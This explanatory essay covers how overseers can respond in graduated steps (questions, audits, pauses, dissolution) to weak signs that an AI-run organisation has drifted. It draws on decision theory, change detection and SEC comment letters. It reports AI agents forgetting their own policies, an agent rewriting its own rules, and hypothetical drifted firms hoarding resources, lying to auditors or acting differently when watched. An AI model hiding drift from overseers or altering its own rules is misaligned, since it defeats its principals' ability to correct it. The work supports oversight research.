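# Graduated responses to uncertain signs of drift in AI-run organisations

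## What drift in an AI-run organisation is and why its warning signs misfire

An AI-run organisation is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, while humans set its purpose and hold formal authority over it. It drifts when its conduct moves away from what those humans asked for. An overseer, such as an owner, auditor or regulator, will usually learn of drift only through signs that sound organisations also sometimes show. A graduated response is a way of acting on such signs without waiting for proof. The overseer responds to weak evidence with a small, reversible step, such as a letter of questions, and permanently closes the organisation only on strong evidence. Bank supervisors and securities regulators have overseen human-run organisations in roughly this way for decades.

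Drift is a lasting departure of an AI-run organisation's conduct from what its human principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) directed or would accept. The definition includes what they "would accept" because no owner writes everything down. A slip that someone notices and corrects the same week is not drift because it does not last. An organisation can drift even if none of its AI systems has a hidden aim, for example when a rule falls out of use and nobody restores it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which adapts the warning methods of intelligence agencies to AI, uses "model and behavior drift" more narrowly, for the gradual loss of a system's alignment (its tendency to act as its makers intended) over successive deployments. That loss may cause an organisation to drift, but so may a badly designed division of labour between AI agents whose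 underlying models have not changed.

### A freight company that stops paying out

In a hypothetical example, three people own a logistics firm that they founded to arrange lorry transport for small manufacturers. AI agents quote prices, hire carriers, chase invoices and manage the bank account. The owners' one standing instruction about money is to keep three months' costs in reserve and pay out the rest every quarter. The payments arrive for two years. Then, for two quarters in a row, the firm pays out about half of what the owners expected and keeps the remainder in its account.

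One alarming explanation for the undistributed profit is that the agents' decisions may now favour the firm's growth or survival over its owners' wishes. A large cash balance also makes the firm harder to direct, since it can sign leases and buy computing power without asking anyone for funds. The Institute's seven indicators of lost control include unauthorised resource acquisition and self-preserving behaviour, and retaining profit slightly resembles both.

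But the accounts could look the same without any drift. Fuel may have become more expensive, so that three months' costs now come to a larger sum. A big customer may have started taking ninety days to pay, which leaves the firm with a profit on paper but no cash to distribute. An insurer may have demanded a deposit. In these cases the firm is following its instruction, and the owners would agree with it once they knew the facts. There may also be a minor fault that an afternoon's repair would fix, such as the payments agent losing its access because the bank changed its login procedure.

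The share of profit paid out is what the literature calls an indicator, an observable measure that is more likely to show an unusual value if drift has occurred. A false alarm is a flag on an organisation that has not drifted. The Institute for Security and Technology separates indicators, which are behaviours that could in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented instances of them. In its terms the two thin quarters are an indication, but they fall far short of showing that the firm has drifted.

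### How far such organisations exist

At the end of 2026 the documented AI-run organisations are few, small and mostly experimental. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, operates the best known. Its gift shop, Andon Market, opened in April under an AI agent named Luna, which chooses the products and sets the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) likened Luna to a chief executive. Co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), although Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff. Another agent, Mona, runs the company's café in Stockholm. In September Andon Labs opened Pion, its platform for AI-run businesses, to a waiting list. Pion's users set the general direction and the agents work without constant supervision. The ventures already on the platform lose money, according to the Russian news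 item *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

A second operator, Skyfall AI, buys small software businesses and hands them to Steve, a network of AI agents. The owner sets rules that sort each action Steve proposes into one of four classes: run it, run it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For example, an owner might let Steve grant refunds of up to $30 and hold anything larger for approval. This arrangement fits the definition of an AI-run organisation well, because the agents make the daily decisions and a human keeps the authority. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that one business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another was earning 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall's own press release described the second business's revenue as "stabilized",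 and an overseer who relies on an organisation's own reports may get similarly favourable wording.

Firms that people run with the help of AI agents are far more common, and they fall outside the definition. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) described two founders of a biotech company, Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, who gave an agent a budget of roughly $500,000 to build a laboratory, which included buying instruments and instructing contractors. The agent was given one project within a company whose course the founders decide. Headcount is a poor guide to whether a firm meets the definition, because a founder with no employees who tells agents each morning what to build is still running the firm. The same article relayed an investor's account of a start-up with no staff and a drug already in animal testing, where agents drove the choice of disease, the research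 and the trial design. If that second-hand account is right, the start-up is on the border of the definition or just inside it.

Such organisations may soon have their own legal form. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, has a draft bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in which an AI agent manages daily affairs. Al Bayan's *لا بشر على كرسي المدير* reported that a single member, either a person or an entity, could fund the company and take its profits; the draft excludes banking, and the plan includes a supervised trial period of 30 months. The member would not be liable for the company's acts except in cases such as fraud, deliberate breaches of law, and certain situations in which the member knew that the company was departing from its lawful purposes. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that James Comer,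 who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the proposal. He fears that the form would shield investors. The exception that depends on what the member knew could also reward members for not checking whether the company has drifted.

### Odd conduct with dull causes

The trials have already produced a fair amount of behaviour that would worry an outside overseer, but the people who run them mostly give mundane explanations for it. The agent Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a small café, along with tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), suspected the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. On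 this explanation, the agent orders again once the record of an old order falls outside that window.

Luna's case is more instructive because it involved a rule. Andon Labs gave the agent $100,000 and a single directive, to build a profitable business. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that four months later the shop was $62,000 down, and that Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. One worker had been late for about 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before, but Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* reports that, according to the researchers, it appeared to have lost track of the policy. They asked Luna to search its memory, review its policies and assess the worker. Luna then recommended dismissal, with a final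 warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative, and humans made the decision.

Losing money does not show that the shop had drifted, since an organisation can pursue its purpose faithfully and be bad at it. The unenforced attendance policy is closer to drift. It went unenforced for months, and might have stayed that way indefinitely if nobody had asked. A cause as ordinary as forgetting can therefore still lead to harm, and it becomes drift in the full sense when nobody corrects it.

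Changes made by the operator can also set off an indicator. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, spent about $38,000 against an income of $9,000. Andon Labs then switched the café to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the agent began to cut its orders. An overseer tracking spending from outside would have seen a sudden change that nothing in the business explained. At Skyfall, two agents kept handing the same website update back and forth, because neither took charge of it and one lacked the necessary access. Steve ended the loop by rewriting its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. This fix would look fairly frightening in an audit log, because it shows an AI system changing the rules it works under.

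Indicators can also fail to flag drift when it occurs. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which AI agents ran a small shop in the company's offices, the experimenters installed an AI "CEO" to stop the shopkeeping agent from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which an indicator that tracked only discounts would have missed. It also granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful.

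All these explanations come from the companies that built or operate the systems, and the one about the context window was offered as a guess. They show that there is often a plausible innocent explanation, but not how often it is true.

### What a flag is worth

Three rates determine how likely an overseer should think it is that a flagged organisation has drifted, which is called the posterior probability. The base rate is the share of all organisations that have drifted. The detection rate is the share of drifted organisations that the indicator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound organisations that it flags.

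People tend to confuse the detection rate, which is the share of drifted firms that an indicator flags, with the posterior probability, which is the chance that a flagged firm has drifted. When drift is rare, an indicator that catches nearly every drifted firm can still flag more sound firms than drifted ones, because even a modest false-alarm rate applies to so many sound firms. If one firm in a hundred has drifted and the indicator flags one sound firm in ten, at least nine in ten flags fall on sound firms. The owners of the freight company would then have reason to look into its thin payouts, but not to take them as proof of drift.

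Nobody knows the base rate of drift in AI-run organisations, and it depends heavily on what one counts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on a network of seven AI-run vending machines, defined misbehaviour as any unintended or undesirable act, from power-seeking and deception to inappropriate emails. By that definition, most of the trials described above would qualify at some point. If one counts only a lasting refusal to hand over money or authority, there may well be no known cases. The base rate could also jump, because many organisations may run on the same model and a faulty update would reach all of them at once.

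### The overseer's dilemma

Suppose the overseer's only power is dissolution, the permanent closing of the organisation. Closing the freight company would strand its customers' goods and destroy a business that was probably sound, so a sensible overseer will not do it over two or three thin quarters. The overseer will set the flags aside and act only when the evidence is overwhelming, by which time the money may be gone. A stricter overseer who dissolves every flagged firm will catch the drifted ones early but also destroy many sound ones. A threshold between these two reduces one kind of loss by increasing the other.

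*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which works through policy and governance or reviews conduct afterwards. Its example of passive preventative oversight is anomaly detection, in which humans are not involved day to day but receive alerts and can then intervene with a control. The paper argues that all preventative oversight ultimately depends on control. If an overseer's only control is too drastic to use on ordinary evidence, the overseer can do very little about alerts based on such evidence.

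The proposed solution is a ladder of responses, or rungs, that become more expensive and forceful as the evidence of drift grows. The owners of the freight company might first ask why the payouts fell and request the bank statements. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could order an enhanced audit, which inspects the firm more closely while it keeps trading, and then temporarily pause its larger contracts. Dissolution remains the last rung. Because asking a question is inexpensive, it can be worthwhile even when the firm is probably sound. Something similar happened at Andon Market, where asking Luna to look through its own records was enough to bring it back to its attendance policy. But a firm that had drifted badly might answer the same request with a lie.

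A ladder of responses needs both a scale of evidence and a response attached to each grade. The Institute for Security and Technology grades warnings from level 0, normal operation, through isolated incidents in deployed systems, up to level 5, at which control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. The institute intends the grades to help organisations agree on responses in advance, but it left the concrete measures to later publications.

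Two existing schemes serve as models. Prompt corrective action, which the US Congress enacted in 1991, sorts banks into categories by how much capital they hold against losses. As a bank falls from one category to the next, its supervisor must by law impose harsher measures, ending in closure. Under the second scheme, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission read companies' filings and send comment letters asking about anything that looks incomplete or odd. The company must explain or amend the filing, and most exchanges end there without a penalty.

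Evidence on whether graduated responses work has to come from fields such as banking, pollution control, hospitals and financial markets, because AI-run organisations have no history to study. Trials of them are only months old, and the researchers running the trials can often read the agents' messages and step in at will, which no outside regulator could do. Nobody has a set of AI-run firms, some drifted and some sound, on which to measure how often drift is detected. The older fields have decades of records, but these apply only by analogy, and the analogy is weaker in some places than in others. False alarms probably tire a regulator's staff much as they tire nurses. It is less clear that a threat of closure works on a network of AI agents as it does on a bank's directors, who have careers and reputations to lose.

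## When a weak signal justifies a response

The owners of the freight company have seen two weak quarters and could respond in several ways. Whether a response is worthwhile depends on its cost, the loss it would prevent and the probability that the firm has drifted.

Suppose that a response costs C and, if the firm has drifted, averts a loss of L. Let q be the posterior probability of drift. An overseer who responds pays C whatever the truth turns out to be. An overseer who does nothing pays L if the firm has drifted and nothing if it has not, which comes to an average of qL over many such cases. Responding is the cheaper course when C is smaller than qL, or in other words when

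q > C/L.

A response is justified when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L, the cost of the response divided by the loss it would avert. If a response costs 1 and would avert a loss of 100, it is justified at any probability above 1%. If it costs 50, the probability must be above 50%. L counts only the part of the loss that the response would avert, so a response that averts half the loss needs twice the probability at the same cost.

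### The rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists developed this rule, which they call the cost-loss model, for people deciding whether to protect themselves against bad weather. In papers from 1919 and 1922, the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström characterised forecast users by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk, as *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* recounts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, cites Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977) for the cost-loss model and uses it to judge what forecasts are worth to different users.

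Several researchers have estimated the ratio for real decisions. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft. At a ratio of 0.125, a highway authority should send out its gritting lorries whenever the chance of ice exceeds one in eight. When the chance is only just above that, the authority is still right to send them, even though almost seven trips in eight will prove unnecessary.

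Warnings of rare events are useful mainly to people who can protect themselves at little expense. Richardson shows that when heavy rain fell on about 2% of occasions, nearly all the value of forecasting it went to users with low cost-loss ratios, meaning that protection cost them little compared with the loss it would prevent. If drift is rare too, its indicators will mostly help overseers who can respond to a flag with little effort or disruption.

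A single yes-or-no flag cannot suit every response on a ladder, because each response has its own ratio. Weather forecasters face the same problem, since their users have different ratios. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single forecast, which either predicts an event or does not, with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for users with ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. An indicator that shows how unusual a reading is will likewise be more useful to an overseer than a yes-or-no flag, because a slightly odd reading may justify a letter and a very odd one an audit.

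Richardson points out that the model expresses all consequences as numbers and supposes that the user cares only about average expense in the long run. Both simplifications are harder to accept for closing a firm than for gritting a road. An overseer who watches only one organisation will never see the long-run average and may reasonably spend extra to avoid one ruinous loss. The formula also has no separate term for the irreversibility of a dissolution, so the overseer has to include that in C.

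### What an audit is worth

The rule does not apply directly to an audit, because an audit only gives the overseer information and averts nothing by itself. Decision analysts use the term "value of information" for the benefit of learning a fact before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Schlaifer (1959), Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1967) for different ways to measure it. Howard's measure is the most that a decision-maker should pay to find out. It follows that information has no value to people who will not change their decision, a point made in the Stanford teaching slides *Value-of-Information*. An audit is therefore worth running only if at least one possible result would change the overseer's next step.

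Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing makes sense only between them. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment, or would do so too rarely to make the test worthwhile. Above the test-treatment threshold, the disease is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing.

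*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) works out these thresholds for feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso, first counting only deaths. In the rainy season, malaria caused 63% of fevers in children under five, above the 3.2% threshold for treatment without a test, so nurses should simply treat them. Among older patients in the dry season, it caused 1.7% of fevers, just under the testing threshold of 1.8%, so nurses should neither test nor treat. Among older patients in the rainy season, it caused 25% of fevers, between the testing threshold of 3% and the treatment threshold of 61%, so the test was worth doing.

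That last result changed once the researchers also counted financial costs. For older patients in the rainy season, the test was worth at most €0.64 and cost €0.71, so it was no longer worth using. Bisoffi and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which health workers still treated patients for malaria after a negative test. An overseer similarly wastes the audit fee if they have already decided to close a firm, or to leave it alone, whatever the audit finds.

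### A thousand firms

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI-run firms have drifted, and that an indicator flags 80% of the drifted firms and 10% of the sound ones. It then produces 8 true flags and 99 false ones, so the probability that a flagged firm has drifted is 8/107, or about 7.5%. Suppose also that dissolving a firm causes a loss of 100, whether or not it has drifted, and that leaving a drifted firm open causes a loss of 400. Dissolution is then justified only if the probability of drift is above 100/400, or 25%, so a flag alone is not enough.

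If the overseer does nothing, the ten drifted firms cost 4,000. If the overseer dissolves every flagged firm, the 107 dissolutions cost 10,700 and the two drifted firms that the indicator missed cost another 800, for a total of 11,500. When dissolution is the only available response, ignoring the indicator therefore costs about a third as much as acting on every flag.

The overseer could also audit each flagged firm before deciding whether to dissolve it. An audit costs 2 per firm and gives a bad report on 90% of drifted firms and 5% of sound ones. Auditing the 107 flagged firms costs 214. On average, 7.2 drifted firms and 4.95 sound ones fail, and dissolving them costs 1,215. The indicator misses an average of two drifted firms and the audit misses another 0.8, at a combined cost of 1,120. The total cost is 2,549. A firm that fails the audit has a 59% probability of having drifted, well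 above the threshold.

Adding a third rung lowers the total slightly, to about 2,333. Before dissolving a firm that has failed its audit, the overseer pauses it and inquires more deeply, at a cost of 10 per firm. The inquiry confirms drift in 95% of the drifted firms that reach it and wrongly finds drift in 10% of the sound ones.

| Policy | Total cost | Sound firms dissolved | Drifted firms left open | Probability of drift when dissolved |
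|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every firm alone | 4,000 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Dissolve every flagged firm | 11,500 | 99 | 2 | 7.5% |
| Audit flagged firms, dissolve those that fail | 2,549 | 5 | 2.8 | 59% |
| Audit, then pause and inquire, then dissolve | 2,333 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 93% |
| Know the truth without error | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, an overseer with perfect knowledge still spends 1,000 on dissolving the ten drifted firms, so no policy can save more than 3,000 compared with doing nothing. Richardson measures the value of a forecast as the share of this maximum saving that it achieves. By that measure, the ladder with one audit scores 48%, the ladder with the pause scores 56%, and dissolving every flagged firm scores minus 250%.

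The returns from adding rungs diminish quickly. The audit saves 1,451 compared with inaction, and the pause saves a further 216. A fourth rung could save at most about 50, even if it never made a mistake, because on average only 0.5 sound firms would still be wrongly dissolved. About seven firms would reach that rung, so it would save less than 7 per firm and would have to cost less than the pause to be worth adding. Each extra rung reduces wrongful dissolutions but also leaves a few more drifted firms open.

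If the overseer ignored the indicator and audited all 1,000 firms, 9 drifted firms and about 50 sound ones would fail, so a failed audit would mean a 15% chance of drift. That is below the threshold for dissolution, so the audits would have no value even if they were free. The indicator is too noisy to justify dissolving a firm on its own, but it narrows the 1,000 firms to 107, among which drift is common enough for a failed audit to justify dissolution.

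Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds appear here as well. If a firm has drifted with probability q, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 400q, and dissolving it has a loss of 100. The expected loss from auditing it first is 2 for the audit, plus 100 times the chance that it fails, plus 400 times the chance that it has drifted but passes, for a total of 7 + 125q. Auditing has the lowest expected loss when q is between about 2.5% and 74%. A flagged firm, at 7.5%, is inside that range. An unflagged firm, at about 0.2%, is far below it, so the overseer should leave it alone.

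### How far the result holds

The audit could cost much more than 2 and still be worthwhile. Excluding fees, auditing and then dissolving costs 2,335, which is 1,665 less than inaction. That saving would cover a fee of up to about 15.6 for each of the 107 flagged firms.

The calculation is more sensitive to the hidden assumption that the audit wrongly fails only 5% of sound firms even when the indicator has already flagged them. An audit may be accurate on ordinary sound firms but not on flagged ones. If the freight company's auditor looks again at the cash balance that caused the alarm, the balance will still be high. Suppose the audit repeats so many of the indicator's errors that it fails 50% of the flagged sound firms. Then 7.2 drifted firms and 49.5 sound ones fail, the posterior probability of drift after a failed audit is only 12.7%, and the overseer should not dissolve any of the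 firms that failed. In that case the audit is worthless, because neither result would change the overseer's next step.

The audit stops being worthwhile well before that point, once it fails about 20% of the sound firms that were flagged. This leaves much less room for error than the fee does. It also suggests that an overseer should look for an audit that uses evidence from a different source. For example, an auditor can clear the freight company more reliably by telephoning the customer that pays late than by rereading the company's accounts.

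Auditing a flagged firm before dissolving it is worthwhile only if the cost of drift is between about 200 and 11,600 per drifted firm. Below that range, auditing and then dissolving costs more than it saves. Above it, dissolving at the first flag is cheaper, because the audit misses one in ten of the drifted firms it examines. At the upper limit, the threshold for dissolution is below 0.9%, and a flagged firm that passes its audit still has a 0.8% chance of having drifted, so a clean report offers too little reassurance to justify the audit fee. According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, doctors treat tuberculosis without a test for the same reason, when a negative result would leave the probability of disease above the level at which they would treat.

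As drift becomes more harmful, the pause stops being worthwhile much sooner than the audit. Once the loss from a drifted firm exceeds 1,000, or ten times the loss from a dissolution, the inquiry does more harm by wrongly clearing additional drifted firms than it prevents by sparing sound ones. The overseer should then dissolve firms as soon as they fail the audit. Adding steps to the ladder is therefore not always more cautious, because steps that protect sound firms also let more drifted ones keep operating.

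The example favours the ladder by counting the full 400 as averted whenever the overseer eventually dissolves a drifted firm, although the firm may do harm while the overseer works through the earlier steps. It may also understate the ladder's benefit by keeping the number of drifted firms at ten under every policy, since a known ladder might deter some drift. The figure of 10 for a pause has to include every loss the pause causes, including customers who do not return.

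Treating an audit as simply pass or fail also understates its value, since real auditors seldom give only those two results. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that when doctors treat a graded test as a yes-or-no one, the standard thresholds lead to too little testing, because the best cut-off for a graded result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. An overseer can likewise set the cut-off according to prior suspicion, acting on a mildly bad report when already fairly suspicious and waiting for a very bad one when barely suspicious.

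### Readings that arrive over time

Each of the thousand firms had one reading, but a real overseer gets a new one every month or quarter and can wait for the next before deciding. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for this situation. The overseer keeps a running score, called the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the readings so far would be from a drifted firm than from a sound one. The score starts at 1. With the indicator from the example, each flag multiplies it by 8, because drifted firms are flagged eight times as often as sound ones, and each clear reading multiplies it by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The overseer concludes that the firm has drifted if the score reaches an upper limit, or that it is sound if the score falls to a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

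The limits depend on how many errors the overseer will tolerate. To condemn roughly 1% of sound firms and clear roughly 10% of drifted ones, the overseer sets the upper limit at 0.9/0.01, or 90, and the lower limit at 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. Three flags in a row raise the score to 512, so the overseer condemns the firm. If the first two readings are clear, the score falls to 0.05 and the overseer clears the firm. A firm that begins with a flag needs three clear readings after it to be cleared. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

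Wald's test suits a firm that either had drifted before the readings began or never will, but a firm that passes this year may drift next year. Quickest change detection deals with a process that is sound at first and changes at an unknown moment. The aim is to detect the change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out Shiryaev's solution, which works directly with the posterior probability.

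Each period, the overseer first raises the probability of drift a little, because the firm may have begun to drift since the last reading, and then updates it with the new reading. Suppose that 1% of sound firms begin to drift each quarter. For a new firm, the probability starts at zero, rises to 1% before the first reading and goes to 7.5% if that reading is a flag. In the next quarter it rises to 8.4% before the second reading. A clear reading then brings it down to 2%, and a second flag takes it up to 42%. Shiryaev proved that, if the readings are independent and drift is equally likely to begin in any period, the best rule is to raise the alarm when this probability crosses a fixed threshold. A ladder of responses, each triggered at a stated probability, works in much the same way.

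At a 42% probability of drift, auditing the freight company before deciding whether to dissolve it would cost about 60 on average, compared with 100 for dissolving it immediately and more than that for leaving it alone. But the 42% figure counts the company's two thin quarters as separate pieces of evidence. If one customer's late payments reduced the payouts in both, the second flag adds little to the first. An overseer who counts repeated flags without checking whether they share a cause will become confident far too quickly.

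Small changes take a long time to detect. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's illustrations, the average reading shifts at period 500 by a tenth of the readings' normal spread. The shift is invisible in a plot of the readings, and Shiryaev's method detects it at around period 1,000. For a firm with daily readings, the delay would be more than a year. Larger changes are much quicker to detect. When the average shifts by the full normal spread, the delay is about 7 readings with a 12% chance of a false alarm, and cutting that chance to 0.6% lengthens the delay to about 14.

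An overseer who does not know how often drift begins can use the cumulative sum, which Page developed for factory quality control. The overseer adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a set threshold. The resets prevent a long good record from hiding a recent change. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, Gary Lorden gave such methods a theoretical basis in 1971. He measured false alarms by the average time until a process without drift triggers one, and detection speed by the longest expected delay across all the times the change might occur.

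These methods also require some idea of what the readings will look like after the change, which may be the hardest thing to know about drift. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) assume only that the changed pattern belongs to a known family. If one member of that family is, in a precise sense, the hardest to detect, they design the method for that member. The method performed well on simulated data and on real public health data. An overseer would still have to specify the family, and could miss a kind of drift that nobody had thought of.

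### Looking more often after a warning

All the procedures so far use every reading. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) limits the number of readings, and its solution resembles a simple graduated response, with two thresholds for the probability of a change. The overseer takes no readings while the probability is below the lower threshold, takes every reading while it is between the two, and raises the alarm when it reaches the upper one. In practice, the overseer can set the thresholds separately, using the tolerable number of false alarms to set the upper one and the limit on readings to set the lower one.

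The probability that the process has changed keeps rising while no readings are taken, because a change could happen in any period. With a 1% chance of a change in each period and a lower threshold of 20%, a process that starts out sound goes 23 periods before the overseer takes a reading. Good readings lower the probability again, which lets the overseer pause. In simulations that Veeravalli and Banerjee report, this method cut observation by more than half and lengthened the delay in detecting a change by no more than 10%. It also did much better than skipping readings on a schedule fixed in advance. For an overseer with a limited audit budget, the result favours timing audits by the current level of suspicion rather than by a fixed schedule.

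Factories had already developed a similar practice using control charts, on which inspectors plot measurements from a production line and raise an alarm when one falls outside set limits. Inspectors normally sample at regular intervals. *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals* (Reynolds, Amin and colleagues, 1988) instead bases the wait before the next sample on the current result. If the average of a sample is near its target, the inspectors wait longer than usual. If it is close to a limit but still inside it, they take the next sample early, which is about the mildest form of enhanced audit. Only an average outside the limits raises the alarm, as on an ordinary chart. The researchers found this substantially more efficient than regular sampling, because it moves effort from quiet periods to suspicious ones.

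*Variable sampling interval control charts* (1987), a doctoral dissertation from Virginia, recommends using just two sampling intervals, one long and one short, which keeps the chart simple. Amin and Miller (1993), in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals*, note from earlier theoretical work that the advantage of varying the interval disappears for very large shifts. This is presumably because almost any schedule catches those at the next sample. Frequent switching between intervals can also be a nuisance. *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* proposes rules that take several recent samples into account before switching, and these greatly reduced the number of switches. An overseer could use similar rules to avoid moving a firm in and out of enhanced audit every month.

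One weakness of the analogy between factories and AI-run organisations is that AI agents may react to closer inspection. Hourly inspections don't change how a bottling machine fills bottles, but a network of AI agents that can read its own correspondence may notice that questions have become more frequent and behave differently until the questions stop.

### Inputs that nobody can yet estimate

An overseer can find or estimate some of the numbers in the example. Auditors quote fees, and the overseer can roughly estimate the cost of dissolving a firm from its contracts, assets and customers. The overseer can also estimate the indicator's false-alarm rate from the share of firms it flags. If nearly all firms are sound, the two figures are close, because nearly all flags are false. In the example, the indicator flags 10.7% of all firms, and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

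Without a set of firms known to have drifted, nobody can measure the detection rate or the audit's error rates, including how often it repeats the indicator's mistakes, which strongly affects the example's result. The base rate is also unknown, but the decision to audit is not very sensitive to it. With the other numbers unchanged, auditing a flagged firm is the best choice if anywhere from one firm in 300 to one in four has drifted. Below that range, the overseer should ignore the flag. An overseer therefore needs only a rough idea of how common drift is, unless that share suddenly jumps. The sequential methods also need the rate at which sound firms begin to drift, which is even harder to estimate because nobody has watched enough of them for long enough.

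Judgement is a poor substitute for the missing numbers, at least in medicine. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of how probable tuberculosis should be before doctors start treatment. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One possible explanation in the review is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating a healthy patient than to harm they allow by leaving a sick one untreated. The reviewers do not treat the calculated figure as simply right, because it leaves out regret and other things that doctors care about. Still, an overseer who would be responsible for closing a sound firm may well feel the same reluctance and set the threshold many times too high.

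The loss from drift is the most contentious input, because it depends on whose losses count. In Burkina Faso, Bisoffi and colleagues found that when they valued an averted death at €3,150, the standard malaria drugs were worth giving to older patients if the probability of malaria was above 52.5%. When they valued it at €525, the drugs were not worth their price even for a patient who certainly had malaria. The owner of an AI-run firm may count only their own lost profits, particularly if the law shields them from the firm's other debts, while a regulator also has to count the harm to everyone else. In the thousand-firm example, an owner who puts the loss from drift at 150 should ignore every flag, and a regulator who puts it at 12,000 should dissolve every flagged firm without an audit.

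## Asking questions and auditing first

In the thousand-firm example, the overseer responded to a flag with an audit, but a letter of questions costs less. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has published its comment letters and the companies' replies since 2004, so researchers can study what such questions achieve. Their findings apply to AI-run organisations only by analogy.

### How the SEC questions a company

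The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several large frauds and bankruptcies, requires the SEC to review at least once every three years every company that regularly files financial reports. Before that, reviews followed no set interval, according to PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process*. Just under 300 employees in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance handle the reviews for more than 7,400 companies, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025). They completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, or about 3,350 a year. Reviewing every company once in three years would take only about 2,470 a year, so the staff have some room to review riskier companies more often.

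The Act lists six factors for choosing those companies: a past restatement (a correction of accounts already published), a volatile share price, a very large market value, an unusual ratio of price to earnings in an emerging company, importance to a sector of the economy, and anything else the SEC considers relevant. Market value and importance to a sector relate more to the damage an error would cause, which is the L in the cost-loss rule, than to the chance of an error. The SEC keeps its other criteria secret, presumably so that companies can't write their filings to avoid attention.

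A review may cover the whole filing, only the financial statements, or a single issue. Deloitte's *SEC comment letter industry insights and trends* reports that the SEC reviewed about 3,400 companies in fiscal year 2024 and sent letters to about a quarter of them. In a letter, staff can ask the company to explain something, correct a filed document, or disclose more in a future one, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). Ryans's *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters* (2021) reports that staff usually want an answer within ten days but can grant an extension. The company can ask senior staff to reconsider a comment. If the answer leaves something open, the staff write again. Once they are satisfied, they send a closing letter, and the SEC publishes the exchange at least 20 business days later. The Division can refer serious violations or fraud to the SEC's enforcement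 staff, who act less often and more severely.

On 31 March 2026, for example, SEC staff wrote to the airline JetBlue, which had extended the expected working lives of some of its Airbus A320s from about 25 years to as many as 36. A longer life spreads an aircraft's cost over more years, which reduces each year's expenses. The staff asked how many aircraft the change affected, how JetBlue had chosen them, and how the change affected its accounts. JetBlue replied on 10 April, and the SEC published the letters on 22 May. Usvyatsky (2026) examined the reply in *Recent SEC Comment Letters Point to Continued Accounting Scrutiny*. The change covered 54 aircraft, about 24% of the A320s, but altered the 2025 results by less than 1%, because the aircraft were old and JetBlue had already charged most of their cost to earlier years.

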